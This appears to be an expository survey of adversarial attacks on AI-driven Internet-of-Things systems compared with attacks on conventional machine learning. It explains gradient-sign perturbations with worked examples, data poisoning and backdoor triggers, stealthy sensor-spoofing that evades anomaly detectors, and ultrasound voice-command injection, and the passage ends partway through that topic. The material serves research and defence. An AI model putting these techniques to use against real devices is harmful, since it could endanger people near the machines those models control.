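# Adversarial attacks on AI-driven Internet-of-Things systems, compared with attacks on conventional machine learning

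## How these systems work, and the attacks they are compared with

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects, such as thermostats, cameras, pumps and cars, that carry sensors and exchange data over a network. Engineers use the term Artificial Intelligence of Things (AIoT) when these objects also rely on machine-learning models to interpret sensor data. Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on such models and defences against those attacks. The field developed around spam filters and image classifiers, which take in a file and return a label. Researchers disagree about how closely fooling a model in a heating controller or a car resembles fooling one of those programs.

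Definitions of AIoT vary in breadth. *Artificial Intelligence of Things* (Siam, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines it by sensing, computing and networking. Sensors collect data from people and their surroundings, learned models process the data, and a network carries the data or the results to the cloud, to computers at the network's edge or to other devices nearby. This definition does not require a device to act, so it would include a wristband that only counts steps. The narrower definition, which is the one that matters for attacks with physical aims, covers networked devices that sense, interpret the data with learned models, and act or trigger action.

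### One reading through a heating system

A home heating system is small enough to follow step by step. Suppose it is deciding whether to warm the living room on a cold afternoon.

1. Sensor: a thermometer reports 18.6 °C, and a motion detector reports four movements in the last ten minutes.
2. Preprocessing: software averages the latest temperature samples to smooth out noise, then rescales all the numbers to the range that the model had in training.
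3. Model: a small neural network takes the rescaled readings and the time of day, and returns a probability of 0.83 that someone will be at home for the next half hour.
4. Decision rule: a few lines of ordinary code call for heat if the probability is above 0.6 and the room is below 20 °C.
5. Actuator: a relay switches on the boiler.
6. Changed room: twenty minutes later the air has reached 19.3 °C.
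7. Next reading: the thermometer reports 19.3 °C, and the steps begin again.

Control engineers call the physical thing being controlled the plant, which here is the heated room. The system is a closed loop because its actions change what its sensors read next. If the model had returned 0.3 instead of 0.83, the boiler would have stayed off and the thermometer would now show a lower temperature. Only step 3 uses a learned model, and everything after it depends on the rule a programmer wrote in step 4.

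The thermometer and the relay have to be in the house, but the steps between them can run elsewhere. Preprocessing usually runs on the thermostat's own chip. The model can run there too, on a gateway (the hub through which a home's devices reach the internet), or in the manufacturer's cloud. Training mostly happens in the cloud, although Siam and colleagues also cover training on the device and federated learning, in which many devices train locally and send updates to a central server. Xu and Li (2026) note in *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* that moving work from a sensor to a gateway reduces the load on the sensor's battery and processor but may add delay and expose private data. Where the work runs also changes the attacker's options. A thermostat that does everything on board exposes mainly its sensors and software updates, while one that sends data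 to the cloud transmits each reading across the home network and the internet.

Conventional IoT security uses passwords, encryption and signed software to protect device identities, communication links and system boundaries. Xu and Li argue that an attacker may not need to break any of these protections in a system that uses a learned model, if changing what the sensor picks up is enough to cause a wrong prediction or control decision.

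### The conventional pipeline

Research on adversarial machine learning usually studies simpler systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the life of a predictive model into a training stage and a deployment stage. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to minimise a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels in a dataset. In deployment, the model receives new inputs and returns outputs. Developers score the model by the share of its outputs that are correct, regardless of how anyone uses them.

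Attacks follow the same division. Evasion attacks alter the inputs to a trained model, and poisoning attacks corrupt its training. Privacy attacks are a third family. They extract information about the training data or the model and are less closely related to physical action.

By about 2004, researchers were showing that small edits to a message could get it past a linear spam filter. Many accounts date research on adversarial attacks to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to images could fool deep neural networks. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) call that date a misconception in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey covering two decades.

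### Altering the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong. Write x for the original input, y for its correct label, θ for the model's parameters and J(θ, x, y) for the loss. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves this problem:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every component i

The limit ε (epsilon) caps the change to any single pixel or reading. For images, a typical cap is 8/255 of the full brightness range, the example given by Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Position*. The cap stands in for the requirement that a person would still see the same thing. Without it, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the model would be correct to label it a dog. Szegedy and colleagues had instead searched for the smallest perturbation that produces a label of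 the attacker's choice.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input states, for each component, how quickly the loss rises as that component rises. The attacker moves every component by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

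δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

To illustrate the step, suppose that an occupancy model multiplies four rescaled readings by the weights (0.5, −0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and adds the results. A positive sum s means "occupied" and a negative one means "empty". For the readings (0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the sum is 0.30 − 0.16 + 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.17, so the model correctly returns "occupied". With the standard logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), the gradient is about (−0.23, 0.37, −0.14, 0.18). The step uses only the signs of the gradient, so with ε = 0.1 the attacker lowers the first and third readings by 0.1 and raises the second and fourth by 0.1, which gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4). The new sum is 0.25 − 0.24 + 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.03, so the model returns "empty", and the loss rises from 0.61 to 0.71.

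Each reading moved only slightly, but all four changes pushed the sum in the same direction. Their combined effect is ε times the total size of the weights, here 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2. For n inputs with weights of average size m, Goodfellow and colleagues write the effect as ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays fixed. With 10,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.5, an ε of only 0.001 shifts the sum by 5. Random noise of the same size shifts it far less because the changes mostly cancel. An attacker can spread a change across a camera's many pixels, but a thermometer supplies only one number, so an attack through the thermometer alone has to move that number by a noticeable amount.

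Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A simple logistic model that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of the altered images wrong, at an ε of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. People could still read the digits. A more complex network misclassified 89.4% of its altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

Later attacks repeat the step many times and, after each one, pull the result back inside the ε limit. This is projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) built a defence around it, in the form of a game with two nested problems:

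minimise over θ the average of ( maximise over δ the loss J(θ, x + δ, y) )

The inner problem is to find the attack, and the outer one is to train the network against it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports that training with gradients taken at the attacked inputs steadily lowers the outer loss, although the theorem that would guarantee this does not strictly apply to such networks. This kind of adversarial training reduces errors but does not eliminate them. An early version, by Goodfellow and colleagues, cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

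It also reduces ordinary accuracy. In *VanillaBench* (2026), the ten most robust image models in each category were 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the median model trained without such protection. Rando and colleagues describe even this "toy" problem, small bounded changes to an input, as largely unsolved after a decade of work. AIoT security therefore cannot adopt a finished solution from the simpler case.

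Attackers outside the laboratory often do not use optimisation, so the gradient method is best read as a test of the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation.

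### Corrupting what the model learns from

Poisoning means corrupting the data or updates from which a model learns. For example, a simple occupancy model might set its threshold halfway between the average motion count of its "occupied" training examples and that of its "empty" ones. If the occupied examples are 8, 9 and 10 (average 9) and the empty ones are 1, 2 and 3 (average 2), the threshold is 5.5, and the model classifies a count of 6 as "occupied". If an attacker adds two examples with a count of 10 and the label "empty", the "empty" average rises to 5.2 and the threshold to 7.1. The model then classifies a count of 6 as "empty", although the attacker has not altered that reading.

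Label flipping is the crudest poisoning method. More careful attackers use nested optimisation to choose the samples that will do the most damage after the victim's algorithm has trained on them. Some try to ruin the model for every input, which its owner will probably notice in routine accuracy checks. Others target a few chosen inputs and leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. In federated learning, a malicious participant can send the server a corrupted model update without poisoning any data.

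A backdoor is a poisoning attack that makes a model give an answer the attacker chose when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs. In BadNets, the first attack of this type, Gu and colleagues (2017) added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a target class. The classifier learned to connect the patch with the class, so any later image with the patch received that label. An attacker who plants a backdoor through the data must influence both the training set and the input that carries the trigger. The trigger can also be an ordinary object, such as the sunglasses and earrings that Wenger and colleagues used against face recognition.

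### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's structure, parameters and training data. The gradient calculation above needs that sort of access. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about these and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker knows some of them, for instance the model's structure but not its parameters.

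Hiding a model's internals protects it less than one might expect. If the model returns confidence scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only a label, an attacker can still search along the boundary where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to craft an altered input, and try that input on the original model, since the same altered input often fools several models.

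A thermostat does not accept queries the way a web service does, and an attacker may see only whether the boiler comes on. Xu and Li consider the labels white-box and black-box insufficient on their own for IoT studies. They ask researchers to state what the attacker can learn, query and manipulate, and what counts as a successful attack.

### The two side by side

| | Conventional AI pipeline | AIoT system |
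|---|---|---|
| What the attacker touches | The digital input or the training data | Often the surroundings, a sensor, the network or another device |
| What counts as success | A wrong output | A physical result that the attacker wanted |
| Whether inputs are independent of earlier outputs | Yes, in the standard test | Often not, because actions change later readings |
| Whether the model keeps learning | Usually not during the test | Sometimes, from data collected in use |
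| Who bears the harm | Mainly those who rely on the answer | Also people near the machine |

Each of these tendencies has exceptions. For example, an attack on an IoT system often needs a perturbation δ that still works after passing through the physical world. *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning* (2019) examines devices that use a classifier to decide when to transmit by radio. A wireless attacker cannot edit the classifier's inputs or training data and can only influence them by jamming the channel while the devices sense or send. But an intruder who controls the gateway can edit readings as freely as any laboratory attacker, and research on ordinary classifiers also includes physical attacks, such as printed spectacle frames and stickers on road signs.

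The two kinds of attack differ more sharply in what counts as success. Tekeste and colleagues treat robustness as a property of the model, which keeps giving correct outputs under attack, and safety as a property of the whole system, which avoids harmful outcomes. A system with a fragile model can still be safe if something else catches the model's errors. Error rates like the 99% on handwritten digits measure component-level success, which is a wrong output from the attacked model. They don't show whether an attacker would achieve system-level success, which is the intended physical result.

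The standard test assumes that a model's outputs don't affect its later inputs, so this independence is easy to overlook. Misreading one digit doesn't change the next digit a classifier receives, but when the heating model wrongly returns "empty", the room cools and the following readings come from a colder room. Some connected devices lack this direct feedback. A camera that only sends alerts can affect its later inputs only through whoever reads the alerts, if at all.

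Xu and Li observe that the boundary between training-time and deployment-time attacks blurs in IoT systems that update themselves, since a reading taken during deployment may later become training data. The difference from conventional machine learning is again one of degree, because many thermostats run a fixed model for years and spam filters also retrain.

A conventional attack can cause large financial losses. US prosecutors described a man who used wigs and fake driving licences to get past a face-recognition check as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. In industrial plants, Xu and Li warn, a malicious input that goes unnoticed may endanger physical safety, while a filter that rejects too many normal inputs can halt production. Physical effects are not always worse than financial ones, since a fooled heating system may waste only an evening's gas. But physical harm can fall on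 people who never used the system or agreed to it.

Three more terms describe how a model's error might lead to larger problems in an AIoT system. Perception-to-actuation coupling means that physical actions depend on what a model perceives, with little or no human check in between. Cascade misinterpretation happens when other components rely on one component's false reading and then misread or act wrongly themselves. Environment-driven drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs because the conditions a model senses have changed since training.

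None of these labels is standard. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (2023), a study of attacks on cameras, uses "perception-to-actuation pipeline" for the chain that starts with a camera image and a deep-learning detector. It also notes that some applications keep a person in control. Other papers call the influence of a system's actions on its later readings a closed-loop effect.

Many authors prefer the term "error propagation" for cascades, and it covers two different mechanisms. *A Survey of Machine and Deep Learning Methods for Internet of Things* (2018) describes devices that depend on one another, so an attacker who cannot reach the target can interfere with a device or condition the target relies on. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) uses "propagate" for weaknesses in a widely shared vision model, which reappear in every system built on it even if no false message passes between devices.

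Drift has the most names, including "concept drift", which is common in machine learning. Xu and Li use "natural drift" to mean non-malicious change in the data itself, such as that caused by an ageing sensor or a household's new habits. This change may or may not reduce the model's accuracy.

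## Four views on how different these attacks are

Suppose an attacker makes a heating system's occupancy model return "empty" while a family is at home. One researcher might stress that the boiler stays off without anyone checking the model's answer. Another might call this an ordinary evasion attack, even though it affects a thermostat. A specialist in vehicle security might ask whether the rest of the system would act on one wrong answer. A control theorist would want to know how fast the room cools and whether the false readings would raise an alarm.

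These reactions match four views in the literature. The division is rough because few authors commit to a single view and some papers support two. Most of the research is on cars, drones and robots, so applying its conclusions to thermostats and factory sensors requires extrapolation.

### Different in kind

Some researchers hold that connecting a model to actuators creates a new kind of threat. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, make this case in a review of 237 papers on computer vision and on the vehicles, drones and robots that depend on it. Their argument has four premises:

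1. In an ordinary vision program, a model's output often goes no further than its own module. In an autonomous machine, it feeds directly into planning and control.
2. There is little human oversight or redundancy along the way.
3. Later components can enlarge an error as well as pass it on.
4. The machine works in a closed loop, so an error can come back through its sensors.

They conclude that engineers cannot contain a weakness in the vision model where it arises, and that a robustness score for the model alone often overstates how safe the machine is. For the third premise, they say errors can grow in sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into a single picture of the surroundings, and in trajectory optimisation, which computes the best path through that picture. If the picture contains an obstacle that isn't there, the optimiser will still plan a route to avoid it.

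Lopez Pellicer and colleagues divide the machine into perception, planning and control layers, and assign attacks to a layer partly by the attacker's goal. A driverless car that misreads a stop sign as a 45 mph limit still detects a sign and can follow the road, but it plans the wrong manoeuvre, so they count this as an attack on planning. They class a patterned T-shirt that hides a pedestrian from the detector as an attack on perception, because the car does not detect him at all. Their example for the control layer is a drone that sends camera images over Wi-Fi to a controller and receives velocity commands in return. An attacker who controls the Wi-Fi link could alter the images slightly and make the drone crash into an object or a person.

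The review also notes that engineers increasingly supplement or replace rule-based controllers with neural networks, and that some systems go directly from camera images to navigation commands. This strengthens the argument because it removes places where a hand-written rule could have stopped an error. The heating system still has such a rule, which prevents it from calling for heat above 20 °C whatever the model returns. A car that maps images directly to steering may have no equivalent rule.

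The evidence for propagation is thinner than this account suggests. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues write that a perception weakness "rarely remains isolated", but they find that researchers test most defences at the perception layer and do not systematically trace the effects into planning or control. Several of the attack success rates they collect likewise measure recognition errors, such as the roughly 65% misdetection rate for adversarial billboards.

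Two surveys of embodied AI give further reasons why errors might grow. The term refers to agents, such as robots and self-driving cars, whose learned models perceive, decide and act in a continuous loop. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that components rarely pass on how uncertain their outputs are. A vision system's estimate of where a cup is may be uncertain, but the planner still receives a single position. The robot then reaches for the cup at full speed when it should have slowed down or looked again.

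Ma and colleagues add that no action is safe in itself. Pushing an object to the edge of a table may be sensible during cleaning but dangerous when someone is standing nearby. Steps that are each safe can also be unsafe in combination. A controller can keep a robot within all its physical limits and still carry out a harmful goal from a higher layer.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From bits to atoms* that the important difference is timing, because physical dynamics can amplify a failure before anything corrects it. The same perception model can therefore be harmless in a purely digital setting and hazardous once connected to actuators. A robot cannot undo a collision the way a service can withdraw a wrong label. They also separate robustness, which prevents failures, from recoverability, which limits the damage afterwards.

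Many of the failures that Ma and colleagues describe happened without an attacker. These failures show that errors can spread through these machines, but not that an attacker could steer the errors towards a chosen result. Feng and colleagues see less difference between accidents and attacks, noting that an attacker's laser pulse and a chance reflection can cause the same failure in a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

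Radanliev, Santos and Maple, in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, extend the argument to agentic systems, which pursue goals over many steps with little human intervention. They sort attacks into three layers:

- Perceptual attacks distort what the system observes, for example by spoofing a sensor.
- Cognitive attacks corrupt its internal picture of the world or its estimate of which outcomes are worth pursuing.
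- Executive attacks take over the route from decision to action, for example by altering a command or bypassing the check that authorises it.

The usual limit on an adversarial example, ε, applies to one input at one moment. Radanliev and colleagues argue that it cannot fully describe attacks on a system with memory. An attacker could deliver a disturbance in stages, each too small to matter alone, or corrupt the system's memory so that later decisions rely on false information. A sequence of altered observations could also gradually steer the system off its intended course, which they call goal hijacking. They would therefore measure how far behaviour drifts over time and how often it breaks safety constraints, as well as the share of wrong answers. Their defence combines robust perception with checks on the system's decision policy and a gate in front of the actuators.

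This framework is mostly a research proposal. Radanliev and colleagues call the risks at the cognitive and executive layers hypotheses that follow from how such systems work, and say researchers lack standard benchmarks for testing them. Their experiments attack only image classifiers, using the fast gradient sign method and one other well-known technique. Their October 2025 literature search returned 973 records on adversarial attacks on artificial intelligence, but only 101 on attacks on agentic AI.

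If attacks on AIoT systems differ in kind, small errors in a model should sometimes produce large physical deviations. The same attack should do more harm to a machine with tighter coupling and fewer checks. Some failures should also occur without a serious error in any single component.

### Familiar attacks on new surfaces

Other researchers carry the standard list of attacks over to connected devices. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Attacks in Machine Learning-based IoT Ecosystems*, sort the threats into six classes. Two are evasion and poisoning. The other four extract information:

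- Membership inference finds out whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Property inference finds out whether the training data had some sensitive characteristic, such as records from people of a certain race.
- Reconstruction recreates data associated with a person, sometimes well enough for a recognition system to accept the copy.
- Model extraction copies the model itself.

Surveys of this type imply, by how they classify attacks, that the familiar classes are sufficient, but they seldom argue for it. A plausible argument is that an attacker can reach a learned model while it trains, while it runs, or through what its outputs and hardware reveal, and that connecting the model to a pump doesn't add another stage at which it can be attacked. The models themselves are also often the same. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list general-purpose image networks used across autonomous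 machines, and say that the networks' known weaknesses carry over. On this view, an attacker still has to alter an input, corrupt the training or extract information, and researchers already study all three.

Liu and colleagues assume so much continuity between attacks on IoT systems and attacks on conventional machine learning that they illustrate poisoning in the IoT with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users. People posted offensive messages, Tay began to produce similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours. Tay had no sensors or actuators, but the example works because the method of attack does not depend on them.

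Proponents can accept that conditions differ. Access is often easier, since someone who holds a device can measure its power consumption, timing and electromagnetic emissions as it computes, and use them to infer the model's structure and parameters. Someone who tampers with a sensor can also poison any training data it supplies. Small devices have little memory or power to spare for security software. The data may also be network traffic, program code or wristband readings instead of photographs.

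The case is strongest for attacks on privacy. Someone trying to find out whether a neighbour's records helped train a fitness tracker's model does not need the tracker to move anything, so actuators make no difference. The case is also strong for many of the systems that Liu and colleagues discuss, such as classifiers that identify devices on a network or detect malicious software. These classifiers work much like spam filters, and they are less informative about machines that act on what they perceive.

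If this view is correct, methods from ordinary adversarial machine learning should work on AIoT with some adaptation, and new attacks should fit into the existing classes. The second prediction is hard to test because "evasion" can cover almost any misleading input. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list one attack that fits awkwardly, which they call semantic denial of service. An ordinary object makes a vehicle's planning software so cautious that the vehicle stops or detours unnecessarily. If the perception model has identified the object correctly, the attack does not use an adversarial example in the usual sense.

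### The system filters the model's errors

An error in an AI model does not always make the machine it controls misbehave. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, describe this as common knowledge among researchers on cyber-physical systems, which combine computing with physical machinery. They found that researchers working on ways to hide stop signs and pedestrians from cars had nevertheless ignored it. The attacks were meant to cause collisions and traffic violations, but according to Wang and colleagues, the evaluations only counted how often a detector missed the object in individual video frames.

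Their argument starts from the fact that a car does not act on individual frames. A tracker sits between the detector and the planner and records each object and its movement. It adds an object only after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after the detector has missed it in several. In the settings that Wang and colleagues take from driving software and earlier research, the tracker drops an object after between 5 and 40 consecutive misses.

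Suppose that a detector misses an altered stop sign in 60% of frames, and that each frame is independent. The chance that it misses the sign in five particular consecutive frames is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. For 40 consecutive frames, the chance is 0.6⁴⁰, or about one in a billion. If the detector misses the sign in 98% of frames, the chance for 40 frames rises to 45%. Real misses tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so an attacker's chances are better than these figures. Even so, a moderately successful attack on the detector may have almost no effect on the tracker.

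An attack that hides a stop sign also has to succeed within a certain range of distances, which Wang and colleagues call the system-critical range. Once a car is closer to the stop line than its minimum braking distance, it cannot stop in time even if it detects the sign, so hiding the sign there gains the attacker little. Beyond the far end of the range, the detector would not find even an unaltered sign. An attack can have a high average success rate over all distances and still fail within this range.

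Fooling the detector is therefore weak evidence that the car will run the stop sign. Wang and colleagues support this with simulations in which none of the published stop-sign attacks they tested caused a violation at common speeds.

The researchers attributed the failures to flaws in the design of earlier attacks and did not conclude that the threat is harmless. They built a stronger attack that concentrates on the system-critical range, and it caused many violations. In their pedestrian tests, even the older attack led to some simulated collisions. Tracking can also help the attacker, because once a tracker has dropped an object, it waits for several consecutive detections before accepting the object again.

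On this view, attacks should usually succeed less often in tests of a complete system than in tests of its model alone. The gap should be widest for attacks that work only intermittently, and it should shrink when the attacker knows how the filters work or when the filters are weak. The heating system's filter, for example, averages the latest temperature samples, which dampens a single false reading but not a steady run of them.

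### The physics decides

Control theorists give more weight to the machine's own behaviour. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, describe the plant with this equation:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) + B uₜ + wₜ

Here xₜ is the machine's state at time t, such as a car's position and heading. The function f gives the state that would follow if the controller did nothing. The controller's command is uₜ, B translates that command into a change of state, and wₜ is random disturbance. An attacker who falsifies sensor readings can change only uₜ. The machine's subsequent behavior depends heavily on f.

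Some physical systems settle when left alone. If false readings keep the boiler off, the living room cools only to about the outdoor temperature. Other systems are unstable, so a small deviation grows unless the controller keeps correcting it. Without correction, a self-balancing scooter that tilts slightly will tilt further and fall. The same false reading could therefore cause discomfort in one system and a crash in another that uses the same model.

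The second part of the argument is that an attacker who wants lasting influence needs to avoid detection. Many control systems have an anomaly detector, which raises an alarm when readings depart from expected values, and some switch to a recovery mode after an alarm. Khazraei and colleagues call an attack stealthy if no system of any design could reliably detect it. They compare the probabilities of different readings with and without the attack. If the two nearly coincide, a detector can do little better than chance.

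This changes what counts as a small or hidden attack. Khazraei and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the sensor data need not keep each change within the limit ε. To deceive a lane-keeping system, for example, the attacker could replace the camera's image with the view from half a metre further left. Nearly every pixel would change, but the result would still look like a normal road. An accurate vision model would report that the car had drifted left, and the controller would steer right to correct a drift that never happened. Training the model to resist adversarial examples would not help, because the model would already be interpreting the image correctly.

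Such an attack is also harder in some respects. Each false image has to be consistent with the movement the detector predicts, and readings from other sensors may conflict with the camera's unless the attacker falsifies them too. Khazraei and colleagues criticise attacks that paste a disruptive patch into the scene without trying to avoid detection, because they expect most anomaly detectors to flag such attacks.

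They derive mathematical conditions under which stealthy and harmful attacks exist, but do not show how often real attackers could meet those conditions. For instance, they assume that the attacker fully knows the controlled system's dynamics, which is more realistic for a mass-produced drone than for a custom-built chemical plant.

The main prediction is that the same false readings, fed to the same model, should do different amounts of harm depending on the machine being controlled, with the most harm to unstable machines. A less obvious prediction is that, for many machines, a controller that returns the machine to its course faster can make a stealthy attack easier to hide.

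### Where the views fit together

All four views can be right about the heating system at once. The attacker who makes the model return "empty" has carried out an evasion attack, and no human checks the answer before it affects the boiler. If the decision rule waited for three "empty" answers in a row, a single false one would have no effect. If the attacker fooled the model all night, the room would cool towards the outdoor temperature but not below it.

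Much of the apparent conflict arises because researchers classify different things. Liu and colleagues classify the attacker's technique, while the other groups focus mainly on its consequences. The stronger attack that Wang and colleagues built is still an evasion attack, although its success depends on speed and braking distance. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe propagation as a serious new risk, but they also chart attacks by stage of a model's life, including poisoning, backdoors, extraction and evasion. One can accept that chart and still think the machine's response is the harder problem.

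The filtering argument also relies partly on physics. Wang and colleagues say that a proper evaluation has to include the rest of the driving software, the vehicle's physical properties and the driving scenario. Their system-critical range depends partly on how fast the car can brake. Khazraei and colleagues also consider whether the plant is unstable and whether the attack would raise an alarm, which Wang and colleagues' analysis leaves out.

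Some researchers expect errors to spread through the system, and others expect the system to absorb them. They disagree mainly about how often each happens. Feng and colleagues say that spoofing attacks may lead to collisions if nothing detects and contains the resulting failures. Wang and colleagues say that component errors do not necessarily affect the whole system. Both statements can be true, and both groups want tests of complete systems in operation.

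A deeper disagreement is about how much control theory can cover. Ma and colleagues argue that the traditional analysis of cyber-physical systems misses failures of meaning, such as a robot following a harmful instruction with mechanically safe movements. Khazraei and colleagues extend the traditional analysis to neural networks that turn images directly into commands, but they define safety as staying within a set of physical states near a normal operating point. That definition suits a car keeping to its lane better than a household robot tricked into fetching the wrong medicine.

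### Six points of disagreement

The differences that remain can be stated as six questions, most of which experiments can help to answer.

1. How does the attacker get in? Lopez Pellicer and colleagues regard changes to the physical surroundings as especially dangerous, since false sensor data undermines every later step. Liu and colleagues treat sensors and device hardware as new routes for known attacks. For Khazraei and colleagues the route hardly matters, because a compromised sensor and an altered network message have the same effect on control.

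2. Does a fooled model make the machine act wrongly? Lopez Pellicer and colleagues expect errors in perception to reach planning and control in most cases. Wang and colleagues expect this only when the errors last long enough and come at the right distance.

3. When does feedback enlarge a false reading? Ma and colleagues treat growth as a general feature of systems that perceive, decide and act in a loop. Khazraei and colleagues tie the damage to the instability of the plant, so a heated room should respond very differently from a balancing machine.

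4. Does one misreading spread to other devices? Ma and colleagues warn that false messages between robots could cause failures across a whole fleet. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Khazraei and colleagues model such a fleet. Their arguments leave open whether a second machine would filter out a false report from the first or accept it as fact.

5. Does a changing environment help the attacker? Ma and colleagues argue that ageing hardware and altered surroundings gradually reduce safety margins. But Lopez Pellicer and colleagues report that changes in light, distance and viewing angle can also spoil physical attacks, so the same variability may hinder both sides.

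6. Do defences made for models protect the whole system? Liu and colleagues assess 65 software libraries for securing models and data, and recommend most of them for real IoT applications. Radanliev and colleagues reply that no single defence works at every layer, and Lopez Pellicer and colleagues find that training on adversarial examples generalises poorly to unfamiliar physical attacks. Engineers may also get protection from a tracker that they installed for other reasons, while an anomaly detector that they installed for security may miss a stealthy attack.

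## How the attacker gets in: the physical world, the sensor or the network

An outsider could mislead the heating system by placing something in front of the motion detector, aiming a signal at it that it was not built to measure, or sending radio messages that the system accepts as ordinary traffic. An attacker using these methods cannot set the occupancy model's inputs exactly, as a laboratory attacker can, but may not need to steal a password or touch the device. Researchers disagree about whether working through the physical world helps or hinders the attacker overall.

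### Altering the scene

A printed patch, a sticker or a projected pattern changes the scene in front of a camera, which then records the altered scene accurately. The attacker needs access to the place but not to the device. In the best-known demonstration, stickers on a stop sign misled a vision system from up to 40 feet away, according to Kulothungan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Problem Solving for Cyber-Physical Systems Security*.

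The attacker does not control how the camera sees the object, so a patch has to keep working when the angle, distance or light changes, or when something partly covers it. Xu and Li add that a perturbation to a model's rescaled inputs matters little for security if no real signal could produce it.

Many attacks that researchers call physical have had little testing in the physical world. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists 29 attacks on machine vision and classes 14 of them as physical. It gives "real-world data" as the test set for only four of those 14, and a simulator for five. The list may leave out some outdoor trials, since it gives only photograph collections as the test sets for the stop-sign sticker attack.

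An attacker who uses a projector doesn't have to leave anything behind. *GhostImage* (2020) describes projecting a pattern straight into a camera's lens, in a beam so narrow that passers-by do not see it, and reports tests on a Ring security camera. The attacker has to keep the beam on the lens, which is far easier with a fixed doorbell camera than with a camera on a passing car. The method also assumes that the attacker knows the sensor in detail and that the detector will crop the image to the part that contains the pattern.

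### Why the usual limit on perturbations fits badly

The limit ε is both too strict and too loose for physical attacks. It rules out a patch that changes only 1% of a camera image if the patch turns black pixels white, because that is a change of 255 brightness steps and the typical limit is 8. It also allows changes that nobody could make from outside the camera, such as brightening one pixel while darkening its neighbour.

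Usually, nobody compares the altered image with the original. People near a robot look at the room and rarely at the robot's camera feed. They might notice a patch, a bright spot or a sound, but they would miss a badly distorted image that exists only inside the camera. The size of the change in pixels is therefore a poor measure of how likely people are to notice the attack.

A better formulation limits what the attacker can do and lets the sensor determine the resulting change. Let s be the original scene, a the attacker's action (a patch design, for example), A the set of actions within the attacker's means, and h the process by which the sensor turns the scene and the action into data. The attacker's problem becomes:

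maximise over a in A the loss J(θ, h(s, a), y)

This still leaves out the changing viewing conditions. Attackers deal with those through expectation over transformation, which means optimising the average result over many conditions. If t stands for one combination of angle, distance and lighting, drawn from a range T that the attacker expects, the problem is:

maximise over a in A the average over t in T of J(θ, h(s, a, t), y)

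A program randomly shrinks, rotates, blurs and brightens a draft patch, calculates how changing the patch would affect the loss for each version, and adjusts the patch in the direction that helps the attack most on average. It repeats this until the patch stops improving.

Suppose one patch hides an object in 98% of frames at 5 metres, 20% at 10 metres and 2% at 20 metres, while another hides it in 70%, 65% and 60%. The first works better at 5 metres, but the second has a higher average success rate (65% against 40%), which is a simpler measure than the average loss. An attacker who knows which distances matter to a car's decision, the system-critical range that Wang and colleagues describe, can give those distances more weight in the average.

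*Invisible Perturbations* (2021) presents an algorithm for designing light that flickers too fast for people to notice but puts coloured stripes across a camera's image of the lit object. The paper describes robustness to changing surroundings as the main challenge, as it was for earlier physical attacks.

Attacking through the physical world is therefore less precise, but it removes the cap on the size of the perturbation. Which of these matters more depends on the sensor.

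### Voice commands that nobody hears

A sensor-signal attack uses sound, light or radio energy to make a sensor report something that is not there. This works because sensors respond to more than the quantity they are meant to measure. Two of the clearest examples involve the voice assistants in phones and smart speakers.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, sent spoken commands as ultrasound, which people cannot hear. Voice assistants have a filter that removes ultrasound, but the microphone distorts the signal before it reaches that filter. For an incoming signal s, the microphone's output is roughly:

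output = A·s + B·s²

The squared term is a small imperfection. Suppose the attacker varies the strength of an ultrasonic tone c in step with a recorded voice m, so that the signal is s = (1 + m)·c. Squaring s gives (1 + 2m + m²)·c². Because c² is a constant plus a tone at twice the original frequency, the result contains a copy of m at ordinary speech frequencies. The filter then removes the ultrasound and leaves the voice.

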